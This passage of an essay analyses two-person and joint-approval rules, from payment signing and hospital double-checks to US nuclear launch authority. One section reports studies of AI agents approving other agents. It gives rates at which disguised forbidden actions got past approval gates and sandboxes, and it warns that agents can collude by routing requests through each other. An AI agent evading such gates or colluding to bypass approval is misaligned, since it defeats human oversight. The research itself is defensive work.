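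The calculation depends heavily on the managers erring independently. A *shared fault* is one cause that makes several approvers err together, such as a screen that shows the wrong account number. Suppose a shared fault makes everyone approve in 5% of bad cases, and the managers err independently in the other 95%. One manager then passes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% of bad payments, and two together pass 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%.

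A third manager would lower the figure only to about 5.1%, and no number of managers could bring it below 5%. Halving the shared fault to 2.5% would help much more, since two managers would then pass about 3.5%. Once it has two reviewers, the company should usually spend its money on finding a different source of information.

#### How many should have to agree

Requiring everyone to agree is only one option. If each of *n* reviewers independently approves an action with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is

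P(at least *k* approve) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *pⁱ* · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* reviewers from *n*. For a bad action, *p* is the false approval rate of one reviewer, here 0.10. For a good action it is 0.95, and the chance of a false refusal is one minus the result. The formula gives these figures for the finance managers:

| Approvals required | False approvals | False approvals with the 5% shared fault | False refusals |
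|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 10% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 5.95% | 9.75% |
| Either of two | 19% | 23.05% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 7.66% | 0.73% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.1% | 14.26% |

Two of three beats a single manager on both kinds of error. The company pays for this with more of its managers' time.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two extreme ways of approving projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, like a payment that needs two signatures. In a *polyarchy*, any one of several people can approve a project, so a project that one person rejects can still be approved by another. Hierarchies reject more good projects, while polyarchies accept more bad ones. Which does better depends on how many of the proposals are good and how serious each kind of error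 is. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the comparison to committees, where the designer can also choose how many members must approve.

An organisation can turn a hierarchy into a polyarchy by accident. If one manager refuses a request and the employee can submit it to another without mentioning the refusal, approval from either manager is enough, and false approvals in the example rise to 19%. To prevent this, anyone who later reviews the request must be told that it was refused.

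A long list of eligible approvers creates a similar problem. Suppose any two people on the list can release a payment, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. With two people on the list, the chance that both are corrupt is 1 in 10,000. With ten, the chance that at least two are is about 43 in 10,000, because there are 45 pairs who might conspire. Companies add names so that someone is always available, but each extra name weakens the rule.

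### Dividing the work and the key

*Separation of duties* gives people different jobs, unlike the two managers so far, who both did the same one. Whoever proposes or executes an action may not also approve it. David Clark and David Wilson brought this accounting principle into computer security in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military policies. They argued that military systems mostly aimed to keep secrets, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records.

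In their example of a purchase, one employee authorises the order, a second records that the goods have arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who controlled all four steps could order goods from an imaginary supplier, record a delivery that never happened and pay the money to a friend. When the steps are divided, the false order has no delivery record, so the payment clerk has a reason to refuse payment.

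This offers some protection against shared faults, because the person in the warehouse looks at boxes and the person in accounts looks at paper, so a forged invoice alone can't deceive both. Clark and Wilson recognised that the principle does little against collusion. They suggested choosing the people for each transaction at random, so that a would-be thief couldn't know in advance whom to recruit.

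Cryptographers found a way to divide signing authority among several people. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a company that signs its cheques with a secret digital key. Giving every executive a copy would make the key easy to misuse, but the safer option of requiring all of them to cooperate would be inconvenient. Shamir's scheme splits the key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

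The two-piece version needs only a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives three executives one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses *x* = 0 at 7. A single executive has only one point, and a line through it can cross *x* = 0 at any number. To require three people, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and to require *k* people it uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point doesn't make any secret more likely than another.

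In Shamir's example, each executive carries a magnetic card with one piece of the signing key. The signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. This enforces joint approval much better than a rule in a handbook, because two dishonest executives can't rebuild the key with only their own cards. However, the device briefly holds the whole key, so someone who has tampered with it could keep a copy. Newer methods let the holders of the pieces sign jointly without ever assembling the key.

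Neither version makes the executives look at the cheque. Three people prove they are present and willing by inserting their cards, but the device will sign any cheque put into it.

#### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Moving money out of the targeted wallet required several people to sign. The attackers had tampered with the software the signers used to view transactions, so it displayed a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The transaction they approved actually gave the attackers control of the wallet.

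All the signatures were genuine, and the wallet counted them correctly. Nobody had to bribe a signer or steal a signer's key. The signers all relied on the same faulty display, so adding more signers who used it would have made very little difference. A signer who checked what the transaction would do, using separate software on a separate device, could have helped.

The same applies to the $200,000 payment. If a fraudster has changed the supplier's account number in the accounting software, both managers will see the new number and may approve the payment. The second manager can check the account number much better by calling the supplier, using a phone number from an old paper contract, than by rereading the screen.

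### When people rely on each other

The arithmetic treats each reviewer's error rate as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. Sah and Stiglitz made the related point in 1986 that an organisation's structure affects the errors individuals make, as well as how those errors combine.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this worry to nuclear security in a 2004 article on why more guards may produce less security. An extra guard may be an insider who helps the thieves. Guards may also shirk because they assume others will notice an intruder. And managers who believe the site is well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

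Corrupt insiders are a greater danger among guards than among joint approvers, because one corrupt guard may be able to open a gate alone, while one corrupt approver still needs a partner. Both guards and approvers can shirk, but shirking has to be severe before two approvers are worse than one. If their mistakes are independent, two managers who each pass 31.6% of bad payments will together pass about 10% (0.316 × 0.316), the same share as a manager who works alone and passes 10%. Shirking would therefore have to more than triple each manager's error rate to cancel the benefit of the second signature.

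#### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide the best measurements of two-person rules. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association between double-checking and errors, and the third only measured how often nurses followed the rule. The review found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduced errors or harm.

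In addition, only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished *independent* double checks from *primed* ones. In an independent check, each nurse works through the prescription and the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, isn't it?"

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory. The argument rests partly on a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues, in which observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required independent double checks for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, or 1%, and a primed check for about 93%. A second nurse was therefore almost always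 involved, but almost never did the independent check that was supposed to make a second person useful.

There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors. This is fairly good evidence that the checks, as nurses performed them, had no large benefit. A moderate benefit remains possible, because only 231 of the 3,563 doses lacked a complete double check, and the results were compatible with double-checking lowering the odds of error by about a third. There is also very little evidence here about independent checks, because nurses did hardly any.

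When policy let nurses choose whether to have a dose double-checked, checked doses had 29 errors per 100 and unchecked doses had 37, a difference that remained after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check. They may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. But the nurses were not assigned at random, so some other difference between the doses may explain the result.

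Westbrook's team later ran a randomised simulation to test independent checks directly. Eighty-two nurses, working in pairs, prepared medicines with errors planted among them. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If one nurse misses 33.7% of errors, two nurses whose mistakes are independent should both miss about 11.4% and so catch 88.6%. The pairs achieved roughly half of that expected gain over a single nurse.

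Part of the shortfall is probably because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. The researchers also found evidence of *social loafing*, or putting less effort into a shared task. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Double-checking produced no significant improvement for them, but pairs of experienced nurses caught 82.5% of the errors, compared with 63.2% for experienced nurses working alone.

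Westbrook also cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. Each second check takes six to nine minutes that nurses could spend watching patients. Many nurses in the simulation study also considered independent checks unworkable on a busy ward. Together, these findings make a strong case against requiring a second nurse for every routine dose. The case is weaker for a few very dangerous drugs, where an experienced second nurse who actually checks independently seems to help.

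Launch crews and ward nurses are at opposite extremes in how far equipment can enforce a joint approval. The Air Force can put the switches out of one person's reach, which works even if the second officer isn't thinking very hard, because that officer still has to turn a key. A hospital can't use equipment to stop one nurse from telling another the answer during a double check.

### Agents that approve agents

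Companies now run AI agents in groups, and they could have one agent approve what another proposes. This adds a check only if the second agent's approval is necessary. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this. It lists the outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and looks for the smallest groups of people or agents that can together bring about each one.

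Suppose an accounting agent can make a payment alone. If the company adds a second agent that can also pay alone, the smallest group that can make a payment still has one member. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*. If the company instead adds a reviewer who must approve every payment, the smallest group has two members, so each payment requires joint approval. They call this *authority separation*.

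The researchers applied the method to 599 outcomes across 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, 597 outcomes were possible. The main agent could achieve 318 of them alone and needed the user for the other 279, so the average outcome required (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.47 parties. In "Full Access" mode, it could achieve all 599 alone. Changing modes added only two possible outcomes but removed the need for the user in 279 others.

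The names of the modes were a poor guide to who had to agree to an outcome. OpenCode's "Plan" and "Build" modes allowed the same 537 outcomes, each achievable by one party alone, although "Plan" sounds more restrictive. In Gemini CLI's default mode, 473 of 552 outcomes needed the user's confirmation. Adding a model as a further reviewer raised the average number of parties needed for an outcome from 1.86 to 2.84 without changing which outcomes were possible.

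Extra agents often had the same authority as the original agent. A Codex agent can create child agents, and each child that inherited its permissions could do anything the parent could do alone, so more of these agents meant more ways to act without any additional check. Codex also has a mode in which another model reviews requests in place of the user. This mode scores 1.47, the same as the mode with a human reviewer, but the reviewing model could also bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

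That identical score shows the measure's main limitation, which is that it counts a reviewer as one more party whether the reviewer is careful, careless or a copy of the agent under review. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that human approvers accept most permission requests. A system that needs three parties could be less safe than one that needs two if all three tend to miss the same problems.

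#### Measuring separated duties

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how much protection a divided system gives. A planner proposes actions, a gate approves or rejects them, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate uses fixed rules rather than a language model. The test had 313 cases, including 117 workable attempts to get a forbidden action through by disguising it.

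With no gate, 98.3% of those attempts succeeded. A simple gate that checked the text of each command cut this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles cut it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, a part of the operating system that limits which files and devices a program can reach, cut it by another 23 percentage points, to 7.7%. The sandbox restricts what an action can do after the gate has wrongly approved it, rather than adding another approval.

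The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran some of the attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6%) took effect. The similar rates give only limited support to the simulation, because the five attempts that succeeded were not the five it had predicted. The protected system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its boundaries did not match the gate's rules.

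Early versions also lacked two of the six steps a gate needs. One let an agent change a file after approval. When the executor was made to check the file again, the system blocked 90.3% of such tampering, up from 61.3%. Another version accepted the same approval twice. Jing found both faults by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

Jing also tried the simpler alternative of telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models given this instruction permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. That figure counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone might grant its own request. It is a reasonable warning about unsupervised agents, but it overstates the failure rate of supervised ones, because a person would have refused some of the requests.

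#### Why the second agent may add nothing

Under separation of duties, people can't approve their own requests, but "agents can, by routing through each other", according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes. Jing's tests did not include colluding agents, so they can't show how often this happens.

The check can fail without collusion. Suppose an accounting agent receives a forged invoice and asks a second agent to approve the payment. If the second agent runs on the same model and reads the same invoice, it will probably make many of the same mistakes. If it repeats every mistake, and each agent alone passes 10% of bad payments, the two together will also pass 10%, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The second agent may do even worse if it reads only the first agent's summary, which may leave out the detail that would have exposed the forgery. The nurses' primed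 check had the same problem, but agents approve payments much faster.

To be useful, a second agent needs some information that the first did not supply, such as the original purchase order or the supplier's account number from a separate database. Someone other than the first agent should choose the second agent and write its instructions, and the second agent should have no power to make the payment. Using a different model may also help, but the same forged document can still mislead both models. For checks that a fixed rule can express, such as whether the account number matches the one on file, ordinary software costs less, and persuasive text can't change its result.

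### Two people to confirm a face

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires joint approval for one use of AI. Article 14(5) covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, which identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

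The rule blocks action by default, so silence from either person is enough to stop it. It also requires the two people to check separately, which the nurses rarely did. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic records of their separate checks may be sufficient. Such records can show that two people pressed a button at different times, but not that the second person looked at the face before seeing the first person's answer. Both people may also be relying on the same blurred photograph.

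The Act makes two exceptions. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, one person's confirmation is enough where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. These are the areas where a false match can most easily lead to an arrest or a deportation.

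## How the United States authorises a nuclear launch

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the US president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Two-person rules start with the people who receive the order, so no missile officer can launch a nuclear weapon alone.

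Critics object that the United States has strong safeguards against a launch the president never ordered but weak ones against a launch the president ordered unwisely. They are largely right about the safeguards against an unordered launch. Whether the safeguards against an unwise order are weak depends on how a handful of senior officers would respond to a reckless one, which no president has yet tested.

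### From Truman's order to sole authority

As Knight-Boyle recounts, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved a directive in July 1945 for the first atomic bomb. It told the air forces to drop the bomb on one of four Japanese cities once the weather allowed, and to drop more bombs as soon as those were ready. President Truman did not issue this order, which led to the bombing of Hiroshima. He could have stopped the plan, but it could go ahead without any action from him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

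The bombing was therefore default-execute through the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August. The next day Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready to drop about a week later. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President", so no more bombs would be dropped unless Truman approved. Japan had offered to surrender hours earlier, which probably influenced the timing, but Truman also told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

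In 1946 Congress gave custody of the country's atomic bombs to a civilian commission whose members the president appointed. Bombs had no locks then, so whoever held one could set it off. When the defense secretary raised the question of giving the military custody in July 1948, Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted a policy paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". The Defense Department reaffirmed the president's sole authority in a 2024 report to Congress.

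Truman was just as unwilling to share the decision with allies. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for a written promise that the United States would consult Britain before using atomic weapons. Truman would only say that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements with Britain and NATO mentioned consultation, but with escape clauses such as "if time permits".

The reasons for sole authority have changed since Truman, who wanted to keep the military from using the bomb. Defenders of sole authority now mostly argue that one person can order retaliation faster than a committee can. Truman's reason supports requiring the president's consent, but requiring a second person's consent as well would have restrained the military just as effectively. Speed is the main practical argument against adding a second person, and it matters most when missiles are already on their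 way.

### The chain from war plan to launch

The times below are for a president who wants to launch before incoming missiles land.

| Step | Who acts | What they judge or verify | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| War plans | President, military planners and lawyers | Which strikes to prepare, and whether they comply with the law of war | Years ahead |
| Detection | Warning teams and their commanders | Whether an attack is really under way | Minutes |
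| Conferences | Senior officers and officials | What is happening and what the president could do | Part of the president's ten minutes |
| Choice | President alone | Whether to launch, and which strike | Under ten minutes, including the conferences |
| Identification and order | Command centre | Whether the person giving the order is the president | About one minute |
| Launch | Missile and submarine crews | Whether the order is genuine | About two minutes for land-based missiles, fifteen for submarines |

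#### Plans and lawyers

Planning begins with written guidance from the president on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's chief military adviser, turn this into more detailed instructions. Planners at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, then choose targets and match weapons to them. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, planners remove them from the target list. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict throughout the process.

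The results go into a "black book" that a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase known as the football. President Carter complained that an earlier version was too dense for quick decisions, so officials reduced it to a short menu. A former aide to President Clinton compared it to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

The president can also ask for a strike that isn't among the prepared options. Planners could put together a small one fairly quickly, with a faster legal review, but they couldn't design a new attack with hundreds of weapons during a crisis.

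A great deal of judgment therefore happens before anyone knows the circumstances of a launch. That helps a president who has only minutes to decide, but it limits what the legal review can establish. A lawyer can confirm in advance that an airfield is a military target, but not that destroying it would justify the civilian deaths, because that depends on what is happening in the war that day.

#### Warning and advice

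American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost immediately. Ground radars can pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. Teams at Strategic Command and at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) assess how likely the attack is to be real, but they don't decide how to respond.

If officers are confident enough, they set up an emergency conference and gradually bring in more senior people. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that this normally works from the bottom up. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably connect the president at once. Some advisers might be unreachable, and the president could ignore the rest.

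When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre convenes a "nuclear decision conference". Only the president can decide to launch. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in a 2021 memo to Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command". His role was to help authenticate the order and make sure that the president was "fully informed" about its implications.

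A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detection, briefing and mechanical steps take up part of this time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. But this deadline applies only to launching before the attack lands. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that the president may instead let the missiles hit and retaliate with the forces that survive. Waiting would avoid starting a war over a false alarm, but the consequences would be terrible if the alarm was real.

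#### From the president's word to launch

The president identifies himself to the command centre with a code on a plastic card known as the "biscuit". Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. When doctors treated Reagan after the 1981 assassination attempt, his card ended up in a hospital bin, and the FBI had to recover it. A lost card is more likely to delay a genuine order than to let an impostor start a war, because the officers would also expect to recognise the president and the people around him.

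The command centre can turn the president's decision into an encoded order and send it in about a minute. Crews receive it within seconds. Land-based missiles could launch as little as two minutes later, so about three minutes might pass between the president finishing speaking and the first launch. Submarines would take about 15 minutes to get ready. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

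Strategic Command measures how reliably crews carry out a launch order, the last step in the process. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes one such measure, the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. A high score means that crews would reliably carry out the president's orders, even if those orders were unwise.

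### Genuine, lawful and wise

A genuine launch order may be unlawful, and even a lawful one may be unwise. Suppose the United States is fighting a nuclear-armed country over an island. The president loses patience and orders a small nuclear strike on an airfield, against the advice of everyone in the conference. The code on the president's card is correct, and lawyers have already reviewed the strike because it is on the menu. The crews receive an order with the right codes and launch the missile. All the equipment and procedures have worked, yet the strike could start a much larger nuclear war that a calmer president would have avoided.

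The codes work well for checking whether an order is genuine. Knight-Boyle considers a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely. That seems right today, despite the sleeping crews and the reported code of eight zeros, because a rogue officer now needs both accomplices and an unlock code from outside.

Only a few senior officers can judge whether a genuine order is lawful. Advisers can tell the president that a lawful order is unwise, but nobody has the authority to block it for that reason.

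### Who wakes whom

Peter Feaver, the political scientist who named the always/never dilemma, divides launch decisions by whether the military or the president starts the conversation.

#### The military wakes the president

In the first case, warning systems indicate an attack. The officers on the line have little reason to question an order to launch, because they have seen the warning themselves and retaliation against a nuclear attack is the easiest kind of strike to justify. If the warning is false or the president panics, they are unlikely to prevent the mistake.

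Feaver told PBS News Hour in 2017 that the military would carry out the president's decision very quickly in this case. He thought it reasonable to ask how good a decision any president would make with half an hour or less, but not to worry that a president might wake up angry, bang on the table and launch the missiles.

#### The president wakes the military

In the second case, the president orders a strike without any attack or warning. Feaver calls this the scenario that people raise over a drink at a bar. The president would still have to call a command centre, and the officers there could send the order within a minute, but they would have no reason to hurry with no missiles on the way.

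Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former senior nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle they would expect officers at the command centre to ask the president what was going on and set up a conference with senior advisers. Kehler said that as head of Strategic Command, he would first have called his own operations centre to ask, "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?"

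Kehler would then have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. Published American policy sets these conditions for considering the use of nuclear weapons. If they were not met, there would be no "entering argument", meaning no reason to discuss nuclear weapons at all. The officer should then tell the president that the military needed more information, rather than just saying no. If the order was illegal, the officer would have to refuse it. Weaver was blunter, saying, "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it".

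Their account is plausible, because a strike needs many people's cooperation and an unexpected order would alarm them. But the law doesn't give these officers a general veto, and the equipment doesn't require them to agree. When Knight-Boyle pressed Kehler on whether officers might carry out an illegal order, he said that he couldn't imagine it but that it was theoretically possible. James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, said in 2017 that if the president decided to act against North Korea's leader in a fit of pique, there was "very little to stop him".

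A president who has time to answer an officer's questions also has time to replace that officer. The military keeps backup command centres on the ground and in the air so that an enemy can't prevent a launch by destroying one. If one officer refused, a determined president could use these backups to find another. The president would be acting like an employee who takes a refused payment to a second manager, but with the authority of the commander in chief.

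#### A reckless order in a war

In the more worrying case, which falls between Feaver's two, a regional war is going badly, no nuclear attack is under way, and the president wants to use a nuclear weapon first. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that a president would be most likely to raise nuclear use in a crisis or regional conflict with a nuclear-armed enemy. An "entering argument" already exists in those circumstances, so Kehler's first test would not stop the conversation.

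The informal check is therefore strongest against an unprovoked order, which Kehler considers the least likely case. It is much weaker during a war, when there are real reasons to discuss nuclear weapons and the dispute is over whether using one would be a mistake. Weaver said he was not very worried about a president going mad and ordering an unprovoked launch, but he saw much less protection against "the president being erratic in a war".

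The law of armed conflict limits a wartime president but leaves broad discretion. An attack must be militarily necessary and must distinguish military targets from civilians. It must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that this last condition could allow even a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians, if it saved 170 million Americans.

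Weaver added that someone would have to demonstrate to the lawyers that the strike would save those people. That is hard to predict in a nuclear war, because the strike might destroy missiles that Russia was about to launch or provoke Russia into launching others. If the chance of provoking a full Russian attack was higher than the chance of preventing one, the strike would, on average, increase American deaths as well as Russian ones. An officer could believe this and still be unable to say with confidence that the order was illegal.

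A planned first strike usually allows more time for argument. Feaver gives the example of a preventive attack on a country close to acquiring nuclear weapons. A president and advisers might discuss such an attack for weeks or months, giving the advisers many chances to change the president's mind. If they failed, Feaver expects the military would carry out the order.

### Refusing an order

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Kehler told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2017 that the military "does not blindly follow orders" (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). The same legal principles apply to nuclear weapons as to any others.

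If an officer refuses a launch order and a court later finds that the order was lawful, the punishment can include dismissal and up to five years' confinement in peacetime, or death in wartime. The officer would have to decide quickly, on a question that legal scholars have debated for decades. An officer who thinks the order is lawful but disastrous must obey or break the law.

The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, described much the same approach when he said he would offer the president alternatives to an illegal strike (Insinna, 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*).

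Proposing an alternative, such as using conventional weapons, might well prevent a catastrophe, but the officer has to persuade the president to accept it. An officer who persuades the president to order a small lawful nuclear strike instead of a large illegal one has obeyed the law, but the United States would still have used a nuclear weapon.

#### Why the crews can't judge

Missile crews are in a much worse position to refuse. The coded order that reaches their bunkers doesn't include the reason for the launch, so they don't know whether Russia has attacked, what the lawyers advised, or whether anyone objected.

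Feaver told the Senate committee that crews presume an order is legal if it comes from the proper authority through the chain of command. Kehler said he and other senior leaders had a duty to resolve legal concerns on the crews' behalf. The crews needed "complete confidence" that others had applied the highest legal standards, from the choice of targets to the president's order.

This division of labour is reasonable as long as someone above the crews checks that the order is legal. If the senior officers assume that the president and the lawyers have already settled that question, nobody may have asked it about this particular order. The crews cannot tell from the codes they receive whether anyone did.

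#### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a missile officer in late 1973 when he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president". Richard Nixon was president at the time, and the Watergate scandal was getting worse.

The Air Force removed Hering from training. He asked for a different assignment, but the Air Force moved to discharge him. At his hearing it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975.

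General Russell Dougherty said that Hering had always attached his own conditions to turning the launch key. But Hering insisted that he would have followed the order, though his conscience would have been troubled if he did not know what checks existed on the president.

The Air Force had a good reason not to want launch crews deciding whether the president was sane. They would have about two minutes and no useful evidence, and if they refused whenever they were unsure, the country could not retaliate. The check therefore has to happen before the order reaches them. Hering had asked whether such a check existed. The president's card does not provide one, because it establishes his identity but not his state of mind.

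#### Schlesinger and Milley

In 1974, as Nixon's behaviour became more erratic, the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, tried to create a check of his own. According to Knight-Boyle, he told military officials to get approval from him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon gave a launch order.

Schlesinger's instruction would have added a second holder without changing the law, but Nixon never tested it. The officers had no obligation to follow it, so this improvised check was unreliable against a reckless president. If they had followed it during a Soviet attack, they might have spent several of the available minutes looking for Schlesinger, delaying a justified response.

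Milley took a more limited step after a crowd attacked the Capitol in January 2021. He was worried about President Trump's behaviour and told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if Trump gave a nuclear order. He also called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning an attack. Milley's request fits the role he later described to Congress better than Schlesinger's did, since the chairman normally joins the decision conference. The role still gave him little power, because he could make sure he was on the call but could not forbid the launch.

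Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, national security experts whom Knight-Boyle quotes, argue that relying on military disobedience without clear legal support is "both unreliable and fraught with bad constitutional and policy implications". The constitutional problem is that a general who can quietly block an unstable president can also block a sane one, even though voters chose the president and can't remove the general. Truman took control of the bomb partly to stop soldiers from deciding whether to use it, and an informal military veto would return some of that power to them.

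Another problem, described in Feaver's written statement to the Senate committee, is that people who find their leaders' procedures unworkable develop their own workarounds, which the leaders may not know about or fully understand. Schlesinger and Milley were trying to prevent a launch rather than make one easier, but a foreign government, a missile crew or the next president would still have had trouble working out whose approval an order needed.

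#### The officers' reply

Kehler and other defenders of the present arrangement reply that critics underestimate the people in it. A president can't launch anything without other people's help, and those people are trained in the law of war. People add risks, but they can also notice when something has gone wrong. Feaver told the committee that removing humans from the launch sequence had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of leaders had considered it foolhardy.

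They also warn that formal checks may have drawbacks. Kehler told the senators that changes or conflicting signals could weaken deterrence and the crews' confidence. The Cipher Brief quoted him as saying, "When we come up with fixes, we create other problems." *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017) reports that all three witnesses said layers of safeguards already existed and advised Congress to be cautious.

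This is a good reply to the idea that a president could launch missiles on a whim before anyone noticed, but a weaker one to the case of a reckless order during a war, which Weaver himself considers a gap. The officers' assurances are limited evidence, because no president has tested them and officers who think public doubt weakens deterrence have a reason to sound confident. Their experience still deserves some weight, because few outsiders know how these conferences work and the officers describe in specific terms what they would ask.

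### The position in 2026

Changes under way in 2026 affect the president's options and equipment, and nothing public suggests that a launch will need anyone else's consent. The Congressional Research Service wrote in January that the Pentagon was replacing many parts of the nuclear command and communications network, which by some estimates has 250 systems. The network still exists to support the president's authority.

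The Pentagon is also revising the guidance planners use to develop the menu of nuclear options. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the revision will emphasise tactical weapons and limited strikes more. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional conflicts where American survival was not at stake. In September, Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026) published testimony in which Colby said the Pentagon was increasing the president's options.

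More nuclear options could weaken the informal checks. A strike with one small weapon is easier to defend as proportionate than one with a hundred large ones, so officers would have fewer grounds to call it illegal. Kehler's question about extreme circumstances and vital interests also comes from policy that a president can rewrite. But a president determined to use a nuclear weapon would do less immediate damage with a small one. Whether more options make nuclear war more likely depends on how often they tempt a president who would otherwise have used no nuclear weapons.

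*Chapter 24* of the U.S. Code requires the president to report a new nuclear employment strategy to Congress at least 60 days before putting it into effect. The report describes changes to strategy, plans and options. Congress has no right to approve these changes, and the report doesn't give it any say over a particular launch.

Critics of sole authority still appeal to the people around the president. During the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, called on lawmakers and senior officials to stop Trump from resorting to nuclear weapons. Under present rules, officials would have to do this mainly by persuading him or refusing an unlawful order.

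In July Trump suggested that he had left standing orders for the military to destroy Iran if its government assassinated him, though he did not specify nuclear weapons. The Associated Press pointed out in *Trump suggests a standing order to attack Iran if it assassinates him* (2026) that the decision would belong to Vice President JD Vance. Sole authority goes with the office, so a dead president's wishes would not bind the new one.

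## Judgment given in advance

A finance manager who has to approve every order of printer paper will soon want a standing instruction. It might tell the software to pay any invoice of up to $500 from a particular stationer until the end of the year, if the invoice matches a purchase order. The manager has then judged a whole class of payments at once, and the software pays each one that seems to fit.

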